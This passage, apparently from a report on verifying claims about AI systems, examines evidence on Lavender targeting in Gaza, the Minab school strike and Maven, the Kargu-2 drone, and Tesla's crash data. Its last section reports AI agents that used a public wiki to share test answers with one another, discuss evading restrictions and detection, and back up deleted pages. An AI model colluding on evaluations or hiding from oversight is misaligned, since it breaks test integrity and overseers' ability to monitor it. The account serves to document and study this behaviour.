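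Both sides therefore agree that Lavender exists, that it combines intelligence about individuals and that a person approves each strike. They disagree about whether the approval was a real decision. The army's reply doesn't resolve this, because it cites rules that require an independent examination but includes no logs or review times to show whether officers spent more than 20 seconds on it.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, plausibly suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that the army is describing how its tools should work, while the officers are describing how they used them under pressure. He also tries to test the officers' account against the army's announcements. The air force reported striking 3,600 targets in its first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, which he considers too many for the ten or so lawyers who might have been on duty. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because ten lawyers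 sharing 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, and the strikes took place more than a week before the army is said to have adopted Lavender's lists. A former military lawyer replied to Elliott that not every target needs a lawyer's review.

The length of the list doesn't show whether the army reviewed it properly either. One officer spending 20 seconds on each person could approve 37,000 people in about 206 hours. Spending half an hour on each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. The army could therefore have reviewed the whole list properly if it had assigned enough people and been willing to wait. Checking whether it did would require records for a random sample of strikes, showing when an analyst opened each file, what else the analyst read and when the approval came.

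Outsiders lack those records, but Lavender's output was probably the deciding factor in some strikes, though how many is unknown. The officers had direct access, B.'s description of his own conduct reflects badly on him, and the army has not said how long reviews took.

Further coverage has added less evidence than its volume suggests. +972 shared the officers' accounts with the Guardian (Fortune, 2024), so the Guardian's story had the same witnesses. The 2026 documentary *NAZA* presented 24 anonymous military and intelligence insiders. Its directors are Rachel Szor and Yuval Abraham, the reporter who broke the Lavender story (Regunberg, 2026). Some of the 24 may be among his original six sources. New witnesses would add evidence, but viewers cannot tell who is new, and Abraham helped choose them.

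The Israeli army rejected the testimonies, according to CNA's *Israel army rejects testimonies in film about AI-powered killing in Gaza* (2026). But Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* points out that Israel condemned the film when almost nobody had seen it, and a condemnation that would have come whatever the witnesses said is not evidence against them. Zlochin (2026) has a better objection in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*. He doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe, and viewers can't check whether they did.

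### The leaked casualty database

In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, reported figures from a classified database of 47,653 people whom Israeli military intelligence considered active militants. By May 2025 the database listed 7,330 of them as certainly dead and 1,570 as probably dead, or 8,900 in all. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. If everyone else who died was a civilian, civilians made up 83 percent of the dead.

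The leaked figures are probably genuine. The army confirmed that the database exists, and several intelligence sources said that the army considers it the only authoritative count of dead militants. When +972 and Local Call first asked about the figures, the army did not dispute them. Three weeks later, after the Guardian asked about the same data, the army said that it wanted to "rephrase" its answer and called the figures incorrect, without offering others. Because this correction came late and included no replacement figures, it does little to discredit the story. However, the reporters received only totals, without the names or the intelligence attached to each name, so they could not check whether the army had recorded individual deaths correctly.

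The 83 percent figure is less certain than the 8,900 because the database leaves out militants whom the army killed but could not name, and fighters who belonged to neither group. If the army had killed 20,000 militants, as its chief of staff claimed in January 2025, civilians would make up 62 percent of the 53,000 deaths. A higher total death toll would probably raise the civilian share. Ben Daniel writes in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026) that Israeli military officials routinely disputed the health ministry's figures during the fighting but reportedly accepted a toll of around 70,000 in January 2026.

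The Guardian's *Civilians made up 15 of every 16 people killed by Israel* (2025) reported a separate count by Acled, an organisation that tracks armed conflict. The count covers only the months after March 2025, long after the events Abraham's sources described.

The leaked totals don't show how accurate Lavender was, because they don't link any death to a recommendation. Suppose every strike killed its intended target and five civilians nearby. If Lavender never made a mistake, five of every six dead, or 83 percent, would be civilians. If 10 percent of the men it picked were civilians, the share would be 85 percent. The uncertainty about how many unnamed fighters were among the dead is far larger than that difference. The leak is strong evidence against the Israeli prime minister's claim of about one dead civilian per militant, but it provides almost no evidence about how officers used the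 software.

### What leaks leave out

Reuters could settle its question about Meta because it concerned a text that the reporter had and the company confirmed. The question about Lavender concerns what many officers did over several weeks, and Abraham published no document that records this. Outsiders can also talk to Meta's chatbots, and other journalists had already reported that some flirted with teenagers, but nobody outside the army can query Lavender.

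Insiders usually see only one part of an operation. One of Abraham's sources said he had added about 1,200 people to a tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. He did not say how many of those people the air force later killed, and he may never have found out. Insiders in different places can also contradict one another, as they did in leaks about the strike on Minab in Iran.

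Leakers also choose what to hand over. In November 2025 Reuters reported from another set of Meta documents that the company had expected about 10 percent of its 2024 revenue to come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that the documents gave "a selective view", that the estimate was too high and that it had later found a lower number, which it declined to provide. The complaint about selection was reasonable, since people tend to leak the files that alarmed them, but Meta could have corrected for it by publishing the lower figure. Its refusal suggests the figure was not low enough to help Meta's case much.

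A leak can also show that an operator has tampered with other evidence. Meta runs a public library of its ads, which regulators search for scams. Documents that Reuters saw in December 2025 describe how staff identified the search terms that Japanese users of the library relied on to find fraudulent ads, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted suspicious results. Their aim was to make scams "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Meta says it removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. Even so, a regulator who used those searches to estimate the amount of fraud would have underestimated it, with no way to tell from the results, because ads that those searches missed could stay up.

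Readers of a leak can't repeat most of the reporter's checks, because the reporter keeps private anything that could identify the source, such as a payslip or a file's metadata. The lawyer who replied to Elliott objected to unnamed sources because readers cannot judge what they know or want. That justifies caution, but not ignoring the accounts, because an officer who gave his name could face prosecution. Readers can ask how many people support each statement and whether they saw it themselves. A newsroom can reduce the need for trust by letting another newsroom interview the sources separately.

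### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 has protected some AI whistleblowers since January 2026. It bars developers of the most powerful models from retaliating against employees who report a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a superior. The law covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. SB 53 would probably not have protected a Meta employee who reported the chatbot rules. An older California law protects workers more broadly when they report suspected illegal conduct to the authorities or a superior, but neither law lists journalists among the people a worker may tell.

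There is no equivalent federal law. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would protect people who warn Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, but LegisLetter's *S. 1792* recorded no progress on the bill between its introduction in May 2025 and June 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's office, which is promoting the bill, says AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages employees from coming forward.

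The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people. According to a guide by Koivula and Koch, it covers contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former workers as well as employees, and has expressly applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. They can report inside the organisation or to the authorities, and in some situations, such as an urgent danger to the public or a risk of retaliation, they can also go public. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU's AI Office runs an encrypted reporting channel and promises feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

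European whistleblower protection still depends on a breach of EU law, so an employee who reveals a harmful but legal practice may not be protected. These laws also would not help a soldier who described a targeting program to a reporter, because SB 53 applies to AI developers and the AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

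## Satellite images and physical remains

Outsiders can study a missile strike without an insider's help because commercial satellites photograph the site, people nearby may film the attack, and the missile leaves fragments. The armed force that fired the missile has much less control over this evidence than over its own files, although whoever holds the site can decide what leaves it.

### Reading a damaged site

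Analysts usually start with two satellite images of the same place, one from before the event and one from after. How much the images show depends first on resolution, the width of ground each pixel covers. The company Planet photographs most of the world's land almost daily at about 3 metres per pixel, so a school 30 metres long is a row of ten pixels and a car is one or two. The sharpest commercial satellites reach about 30 centimetres, enough to see a hole in a roof but not to recognise a person. With coarse pixels, an analyst can mistake a shadow or a patch of wet ground for a crater.

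The other limit is revisit time, the gap between usable pictures. If a building is intact in Monday's image and in ruins in Thursday's, the images can't show whether one missile hit it or two, or whether a bulldozer did part of the damage. Clouds lengthen the gap, and governments can too. In 2001, while it was bombing Afghanistan, the United States bought exclusive rights to the best commercial images of the country.

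Satellite images clearly show a collapsed roof but can miss blown-out walls under an intact one. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud. Analysts compare two passes to find buildings whose radar echo has changed, though construction work can also change the echo.

To locate a video, an analyst matches fixed objects in the frame, such as a water tower or the spacing of windows, to a satellite image. The main risk is mistaking a similar-looking street somewhere else for the right one, and each extra match reduces that risk. Shadows give the time of day. In Minab, a city in southern Iran, shadows turn by about one degree every three minutes on a late-February morning, so an analyst who misjudges a shadow's direction by 5 degrees gets the time wrong by about 15 minutes. Shadows are much less useful for finding the date, because the sun follows nearly the same path on 28 February as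 in mid-October. To date the video, the analyst needs other evidence, such as the earliest copy online.

The last step is to identify the weapon. A fragment may carry a part number or a maker's code, and footage may show the shape of a missile's wings. But somebody may have moved or planted the fragment, blurry footage can make two missiles look alike, and several armies may own the same model.

### The school in Minab

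On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) reports that bombs began to fall on Tehran at about 9:40 that morning, and the school's staff phoned parents to collect their children early. One father picked up his ten-year-old son, headed for the supermarket, and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

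Outside investigators couldn't visit the site. Iran kept most foreign journalists out and shut down the internet, and the victims' families feared retribution if they spoke. Even so, Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths, spent months searching public sources and identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. It puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media had said 168, so in this case the government seems to have given a roughly correct number, even though it had an obvious interest in what the number was.

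The first good evidence about the attack itself came four days later, when NPR's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026) used Planet's pictures to show damage to a health clinic and other buildings near the school. All stood on or beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Corey Scher, a researcher at Oregon State University, said the strike points looked like "pretty clean detonation centroids", meaning each blast had a clear centre. Jeffrey Lewis, a specialist in satellite imagery at Middlebury College, said the targeting was very precise and that missiles had hit almost every building in the compound. NPR's *Video appears to show U.S. cruise missile striking Iranian school compound* (2026) later put the number of buildings at seven.

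Older images showed that the school had once been part of the base. It was walled off between 2013 and 2016, and the clinic was walled off between 2022 and 2023. Lewis suggested that American planners might not have updated their target list. The damage to the clinic weakly supports his theory. An old list would have included both buildings, but an attacker who wanted to flatten everything around the base would also have hit both.

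Lewis thought the United States was more likely than Israel to have carried out the attack, given the weapons used and how far south-east Minab lies. Israel's army said it knew of no Israeli operation there. On 7 March President Donald Trump blamed Iran.

### Identifying the missile

The next day Bellingcat, a group that investigates using public images, published an analysis of a clip that Iran's Mehr News Agency had released. According to TRT World's *Footage shows US missile hitting near Iranian elementary school*, the clip shows a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting the Guard's base while smoke is already rising from the school. NPR traced the camera's position to a building site across the street and matched the sign at the clinic's entrance to known details of the compound. It added that AI-generated war videos seldom include such details of an obscure place. This check will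 become less reliable as video generators improve, but someone who faked the clip could not also have put the damage into Planet's images.

Sky News' *New evidence challenges Trump claim about deadly girls school strike* (2026) said the clip suggested that a Tomahawk had hit the school. This was a reasonable inference, but the clip shows the missile hitting the base. That difference mattered more once analysts worked out the sequence of strikes. Bellingcat's *Two Waves of Bombing* examined two further videos and concluded from the shadows that time had passed between strikes. In July, Democracy Now!'s *Trump Says Images of Bombed Iran School Could Be “AI”* (2026) presented findings by Sky News and Forensic Architecture, a research group that reconstructs attacks from images, that a second wave had hit the neighbourhood while families and rescuers were there. Samaneh Moafi of Forensic Architecture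 said that the Tomahawk's profile is visible in footage of the second wave and that no other party to the war has the missile.

The clearest footage identifies who attacked the compound, but it doesn't rule out a stray Iranian missile hitting the school earlier that morning. The satellite images make this unlikely. Suppose buildings cover 15 percent of the ground in and around the base. A stray missile would then hit a building about 15 times in 100, while a missile aimed at the school might hit it 90 times in 100. The clean hit on the school would therefore be about six times as likely if the missile was aimed than if it was a stray. The hits on the other six buildings don't multiply that figure, because they could all be American even if the seventh was a stray. An Iranian missile would also have had to go astray at almost the same place and time as an American attack.

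The provenance of the videos is also a problem. Mehr is an Iranian agency, and Iran's foreign ministry released the two later videos, so everyone who analysed them relied on footage that one side had chosen to publish. If Sky News, NPR and Bellingcat agree about the Mehr clip, that shows they located it correctly, but they still relied on a single source. The fragments are weaker evidence still, because no outside investigator could collect them. Trump suggested in July, without offering evidence, that images of American missile parts at the site could be "AI generated". Planet's images don't depend on Iran, and they fit the footage.

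On 11 March the New York Times reported that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and the Washington Post (2026) confirmed this with a US official and a person familiar with the targeting. WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165* cites a person familiar with the finding, who said that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had used coordinates based on outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). These leaks need the same checks as any others, but they support the outsiders' conclusions well because the investigators had internal records, while NPR had only pictures. Lewis had used those pictures to propose both the right country and the probable mistake a week before the leak.

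### Where the images stop

None of this evidence shows how the target was chosen. Like the blast injuries in Gaza, the crater would be the same whether an analyst had taken the building from an old list, a program had proposed it, or a commander had known it was a school and ordered the strike anyway.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran concluded in September that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that neither a stray missile nor an attack on the base explained the damage, according to Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. That rules out an accident in flight, which is as much as physical evidence can show on this point. It doesn't establish that anyone meant to hit a school, because a planner who believed the building was a barracks would have aimed at the same building.

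### Who or what chose the target

People began speculating about AI within days. Reporters had already linked Anthropic's model Claude to the US capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how much the military had relied on AI in its strikes on Iran.

The US military certainly used AI in its campaign against Iran. The main program is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence, suggests targets and helps staff plan strikes. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with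 Maven's help. But Maven may have contributed little to any particular strike.

On 18 March, Albergotti (2026) gave the opposite explanation in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. Former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told him that human analysts had missed both changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. The compound had probably been on a target list that the military had built over decades, while AI mostly helped to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti concluded that the speculation about AI was wrong.

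That was too strong for the evidence he had. Much of the article describes how the military normally chooses targets, using phrases such as "would have been" and "likely", and his sources didn't know whether anyone had requested a computer check of the images for this site. They had good reasons to think that the original mistake was human, but they couldn't say what Maven had shown the people who approved the strike. Those who argued the opposite had no better access. Six days later, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, which is an informed opinion about such weapons but not evidence about Minab.

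Later leaks added detail and some contradictions. A US official told the Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school as early as seven years before, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it. In *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported for CNN in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that their intelligence was badly out of date, which two of his sources attributed to "expediency". Both accounts can be true, because commanders could know that a file was old without knowing that the building was a school. But the first implies that planners lacked information, and the second that commanders knew they might lack it and went ahead.

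### Bloomberg's account of the review

In September Bloomberg reported on the Pentagon's own review of the strike, citing officials involved in it. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter critical of the Trump administration, summarises the report. According to Erfan, the officials described three failures that compounded one another:

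- The intelligence was out of date. A satellite image from 2018 already showed painted walls, a soccer pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that had no connection to the main intelligence database.
- The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 percent. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no such official reviewed the site.
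- Staff relied too heavily on Maven. Work that had once taken hours took minutes, and some personnel reportedly expected the program to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab. It didn't.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven that re-check intelligence and flag errors that human reviewers have missed. Erfan treats this as close to an admission, but it is weaker than that, because a company may improve a product after any accident, and American courts generally don't accept such repairs as proof of fault. The change does suggest that Maven lacked these functions in February. If so, the staff's reported expectation was based on a mistake about what the program could do.

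Bloomberg's account is the best public evidence that an AI system took part in this strike, because its sources had worked on the review. It is weaker evidence that the system changed the result. In that account, Maven failed to give a warning, so its effect depends on whether staff with hours to review the same target and no Maven would have caught the error. The 2018 image was clear enough for a person to recognise a school, and one analyst did, but the error had survived for years before the war, when nobody was in a hurry. If the military had kept the staff cuts and the unconnected databases but removed Maven, the school might still have been on the list. Maven's largest effect may have been to make 1,000 targets a day possible.

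The sources also disagree about warnings. Bloomberg reports that Maven didn't flag the stale intelligence. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), following CNN, describes alerts in the Pentagon's target-development platform for users to re-verify old intelligence. The two accounts may concern different programs, or some of the insiders may be wrong, which the logs would resolve.

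Several headlines went further than the articles beneath them. According to Erfan's headline, the Pentagon blamed AI, but the Pentagon had published nothing, and the officials named AI as one of three failures. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, identifies the basic problem as an intelligence record that did not reflect changes at the site. In O'Connor's article on how AI "betrayed" the war, former officials say that the systems largely worked as programmed. That is compatible with Bloomberg's account, since a system can work as intended and still help people approve targets faster than they can check them.

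More automation might have prevented the strike. Albergotti points out that an internet search would have found the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that some targeting experts want targets automatically compared with services such as Google Maps. This would flag schools that appear on a public map, though somebody would still have to act on the alert.

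### What the Pentagon has not published

The UN mission of independent experts issued its report on 17 September. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks. That standard is lower than the one a criminal court would need to convict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, explains that the mission attributed the Minab strike to a reckless failure to verify the target, and argues that it could have said more to make its case convincing. The finding doesn't depend on whether AI was used, because failing to verify a target is the same failure whether a person or a program proposed it. The US State Department dismissed the findings as not credible and called the Human Rights Council, which had appointed the experts, anti-American. Its response didn't address the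 evidence about the school.

By mid-September the Pentagon had still not released its review, although officials told Bloomberg it had been nearly complete for months. Cohen's sources said Central Command had held the findings since April and let only a handful of officers see them. Hegseth had promised to release the review "when the appropriate time is right".

The military also didn't complete its usual three-stage assessment of the strike. According to Cohen, the first two stages were complete within a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. Nobody ordered the third, in which DIA analysts would normally study all the relevant images and intelligence. One source called this "damage control", because an earlier DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. A US official said that the separate investigation was meant to replace the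 third stage and that the two couldn't run at once, but the source said they could have. In either case, nobody wrote the third-stage analysis, so a court can't later order the military to release it.

After a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and described the operation in less than a month. Its longer delay over Minab suggests that the findings are embarrassing, but the embarrassment could come from the staff cuts, the ignored warnings or Maven. A useful release would show when somebody last opened the file on the building, what Maven displayed to the people reviewing it, and who dismissed any warning.

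Satellite images could help show how often the target list was wrong, which the leaks don't address. By the end of the first month, the campaign had struck 13,000 targets. A researcher could map the damage, draw 300 struck sites at random and check older images for signs that a site had stopped being military. If 9 of the 300 had visibly become schools, clinics or housing, that would suggest an error rate of about 3 percent, give or take 2 points. This would be a minimum, because a barracks can become a clinic without changing on the outside. The estimate also wouldn't separate errors that Maven made worse from errors that were simply old.

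### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Physical remains can identify a weapon capable of choosing its own targets without showing whether it ever did. In March 2021 the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitored the arms embargo on the country, reported on fighting from the previous year. It wrote that drones and "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down retreating forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar.

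The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge and dives onto its target. The panel was investigating violations of the embargo on Libya, and its photographs of Kargu-2 wreckage there were strong evidence of one. Someone had shipped the drone to Libya, which the embargo prohibited however it was flown.

The panel also wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator, but it hadn't established that any Kargu-2 had selected a target by itself or killed anybody. It wrote that the drones had "remotely engaged" the retreating forces, which could equally mean that people were flying them remotely. In May 2021 New Scientist reported that drones might have attacked people autonomously for the first time, and some later headlines stated this as fact. STM's chief executive later said that the drone can't select and attack a target unless an operator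 presses a button. He had an interest in saying so, but the wreckage is consistent with his claim.

A drone that a person steers into a truck leaves the same debris as one that finds the truck with its own camera. A recording of radio traffic would be better evidence. If it shows no control signal during the attack, a person probably wasn't steering the drone, although an operator could still have picked the truck before the signal stopped.

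### Heat from data centers

Pictures can also test claims about AI companies' sites. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was running gas turbines beside its data center in Memphis, Tennessee. Aerial photographs obtained by the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group, showed 35 turbines. The city's mayor said only 15 were on. The group then had an aircraft photograph the site with a thermal camera, and at least 33 turbines were giving off heat. That one flight refuted the mayor's statement for that day, but it couldn't show how hard each turbine was working or whether all of them had been running a week earlier.

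Epoch AI, a research institute, uses satellite images to estimate the power of large data centers. Chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so its researchers count the cooling units on the roof or beside the building, measure their fans and work out how much heat the units could remove. The result is closer to the most power the site could use than to what it is using, because companies install spare units and may take months to fill a hall with chips.

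A rough calculation shows how much follows from such an estimate. Suppose the cooling could support 100 megawatts, and each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and the cooling. The building could then hold about 70,000 chips. If each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, in 90 days they could perform

70,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁶ operations.

An outsider could use that figure to challenge a company that said it had trained a much larger model there in three months. Dated images could also expose a false claim about when training took place, if they show that the cooling units arrived later. But the estimate depends on a guess about the type of chip, because the roof hides the chips, and a newer chip could do several times as much work with the same power.

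This method cannot show how the resulting model behaves. A chip gives off much the same heat whether it is being used to train a new model, help a student with algebra or tell a man that his mother is spying on him.

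## Digital traces recovered without the operator

A model that acts on the world usually has to put data on a machine that its operator doesn't own. A driver-assistance system stores camera data in the customer's car. An agent that edits a web page leaves an entry in the website's log, and an insurer's message to a nursing home may stay on the home's email server. The operator can delete its own copies but may not know that others exist.

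These traces are most useful when an operator claims to have no record, because a copy on somebody else's machine can disprove the claim.

### Copying a device before switching it on

When most computers delete a file, they mark its space as free and leave the contents there until other data overwrites them. A deleted file can therefore survive for years on an unused computer, then disappear within minutes once somebody switches the computer on. During startup, the computer writes new log entries and may install updates, and either can overwrite the file. Many flash chips also clear free space in the background whenever they have power. If the device can reach a network, its maker may be able to change it remotely.

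An examiner therefore leaves the device off and reads its storage directly. The examiner either removes the chip or uses a write blocker, hardware that allows reading but blocks any command to change the data. The resulting forensic copy contains every bit in the storage, including deleted files that remain in free space, which a copy of only the visible files would miss.

The examiner then computes a hash, a short string that a formula derives from the copy's entire contents. With the common SHA-256 formula, "hello" gives a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Changing a single bit in the copy of a car's computer alters its hash just as thoroughly. If both sides in a lawsuit write down the hash on the day the copy is made, either can recompute it a year later to check whether anyone has altered the copy.

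A hash can't reveal tampering that happened before it was computed. If somebody planted a file on Monday and the examiner computed the hash on Tuesday, the copy would pass every later check. For the period before the copying, courts look at the chain of custody, which is the written record of who held the device, when, and what they did to it. A gap in that record lets the other side suggest tampering, though it doesn't prove it.

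Outsiders also need the owner's permission or a court's help to copy a device, and a perfect copy may be unreadable if the maker encrypted the storage and kept the key.

### The missing crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for a phone he had dropped. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was severely injured. Benavides Leon's family and Angulo sued Tesla and sought the "collision snapshot", a file recording what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. Tesla said it didn't have the file.

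In the Washington Post article *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, Thadani and Siddiqui reconstructed what had happened to the data snapshot. The car uploaded it to Tesla's servers immediately after the crash, and the servers sent back an automatic confirmation. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely do. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's Autopilot computer to a Tesla service center, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later stated that he had never powered on the computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

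The police still had the computer in 2024, when the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered it. Tesla proposed switching it on to see what it held. A hacker known online as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, replied that he would recommend exactly that to someone who wanted to destroy evidence. After a long negotiation, the two sides agreed on terms for him to read the data. That October, he opened a forensic copy of the computer's contents and within minutes found the crash data, marked for deletion, and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

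The confirmation damaged Tesla's position more than the crash data did, because it showed that the company had received the file within moments of the crash. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. One of its engineers testified that someone there had probably deleted the copy in the central database, so both statements can be true only if another copy survived.

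Tesla accepted the data as genuine and relied on it at trial, so the hacker's custody of the evidence hardly mattered. It could otherwise have been a weak point, because he worked anonymously for one side and never testified, and the computer had spent five years in storage after being in Tesla's own workshop.

According to the data, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and a pedestrian at about 116 feet, and it planned a path through the place where the couple stood. At 62 mph a car covers 91 feet a second, so the two detections came about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, argued that McGee would have had plenty of time to react if he had been watching the road. The distances don't show whether Smith was right, because they only measure how far away the obstacles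 were when the software recognised them, and an attentive driver might have noticed the signs and reflectors at the end of the road much earlier.

The data also leaves some doubt about how much Autopilot changed the result. Under full braking, a modern car on a dry road stops from 62 mph in roughly 130 feet. A car that braked fully at the first detection could have stopped in time, while one that waited until it detected the pedestrian, at 116 feet, probably could not. But Tesla has said that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot.

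In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks the verdict down into $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages.

### Did Tesla hide the data?

Tesla said it had made a mistake and honestly hadn't thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million*. Smith called the company "clumsy". A lawyer for the plaintiffs told the Post that too much had gone wrong for it to be unintentional. Judge Beth Bloom did not find "sufficient evidence" of intent, but she ordered Tesla to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving the data. That penalty was mild compared with what courts can impose when evidence goes missing.

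The forensic copy proves what Tesla's servers received, but not what the employees who answered the plaintiffs' requests knew. The withdrawn testimony looks bad for Tesla, but a Tesla technician had the Autopilot computer in his workshop in 2019 and the data on it survived, which would be odd if the company had set out to destroy that data. Smith also told the jury that Tesla would never have hidden the data because the data helped its case. That argument is weaker, since it works only if somebody at Tesla had looked at the data, and Tesla says it couldn't find it.

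Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups filed briefs supporting it in July. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment. U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, summarises a brief against making carmakers liable for not adopting non-standard features. A win on either ground may reduce or eliminate the damages, but it would not make the record of the upload less convincing.

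Other families may not be able to recover data this way. The police happened to keep the computer, nothing overwrote the file in five years, and the plaintiffs found one of the few people able to read it. Greentheonly told the Post that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a quiet wiki

In the next case the traces were on a public website, so finding them took no device or lawsuit. DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers that anyone can edit, had received about 20 edits in ten years when AI agents began using it as a message board in the spring of 2026. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen found the posts in late August while searching the web for misbehaving agents. Their report, collusion.wiki's *Discovery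 of a new OpenAI agent message board*, came out on 4 September. They counted about 18,000 posts, roughly 17,000 of them on DseWiki and the rest on other sites.

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages a moderator had deleted in June. The agents were working through timed rounds of questions that required looking things up on the web, and they used the wiki to pass answers to one another. They also discussed how to get around their restrictions and avoid detection. When the moderator started deleting pages, the agents set up backups.

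Anyone could confirm that the posts existed. Linking them to a company took more work, and the researchers had four main grounds.

The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, and about half of these, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a connection with OpenAI. The names are weak evidence of a real connection, because anyone can type any name into a wiki. Some models from other companies have also identified themselves as ChatGPT, probably because their training data included ChatGPT's writing. The names are also not independent pieces of evidence, since the agents could read one another's posts and copy a naming style.

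**Network addresses.** About 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. An address in a server log is fairly hard to fake, because the server sends its reply there. OpenAI sometimes uses Azure, but so do many other companies, and anyone with a credit card can rent a machine on it. The high percentage is better evidence that the agents had a single operator than that the operator was OpenAI, since unrelated pranksters would have come from many networks. One decision to run the agents on Azure would explain nearly all of the 17,000 edits' addresses, so they shouldn't be counted as separate pieces of evidence about OpenAI.

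SiliconANGLE dates the first successful post to 24 May and the end of the editing to 22 June. Over those 30 days the wiki received an edit every two and a half minutes on average, after a decade with about two a year. A few determined people could sustain that rate and a simple spam program could exceed it, so the rate alone does not show that AI agents were responsible. But the researchers also told Reuters that the agents worked at superhuman speed and concentrated on the kind of technical question that AI companies use to test models. Together, these details make it close to certain that AI agents wrote the posts. They barely help to establish whether the agents were OpenAI's or a rival's, because the companies test their models in similar ways.

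On 21 June, addresses on OpenAI's San Francisco network first appeared in the wiki's records, opening pages the way a person would. The editing stopped the next day. This is the best of the four grounds, but it has an innocent explanation. Somebody might have told OpenAI's staff about a wiki full of OpenAI names, and the moderator's deletions might have driven the real operator away at about the same time.

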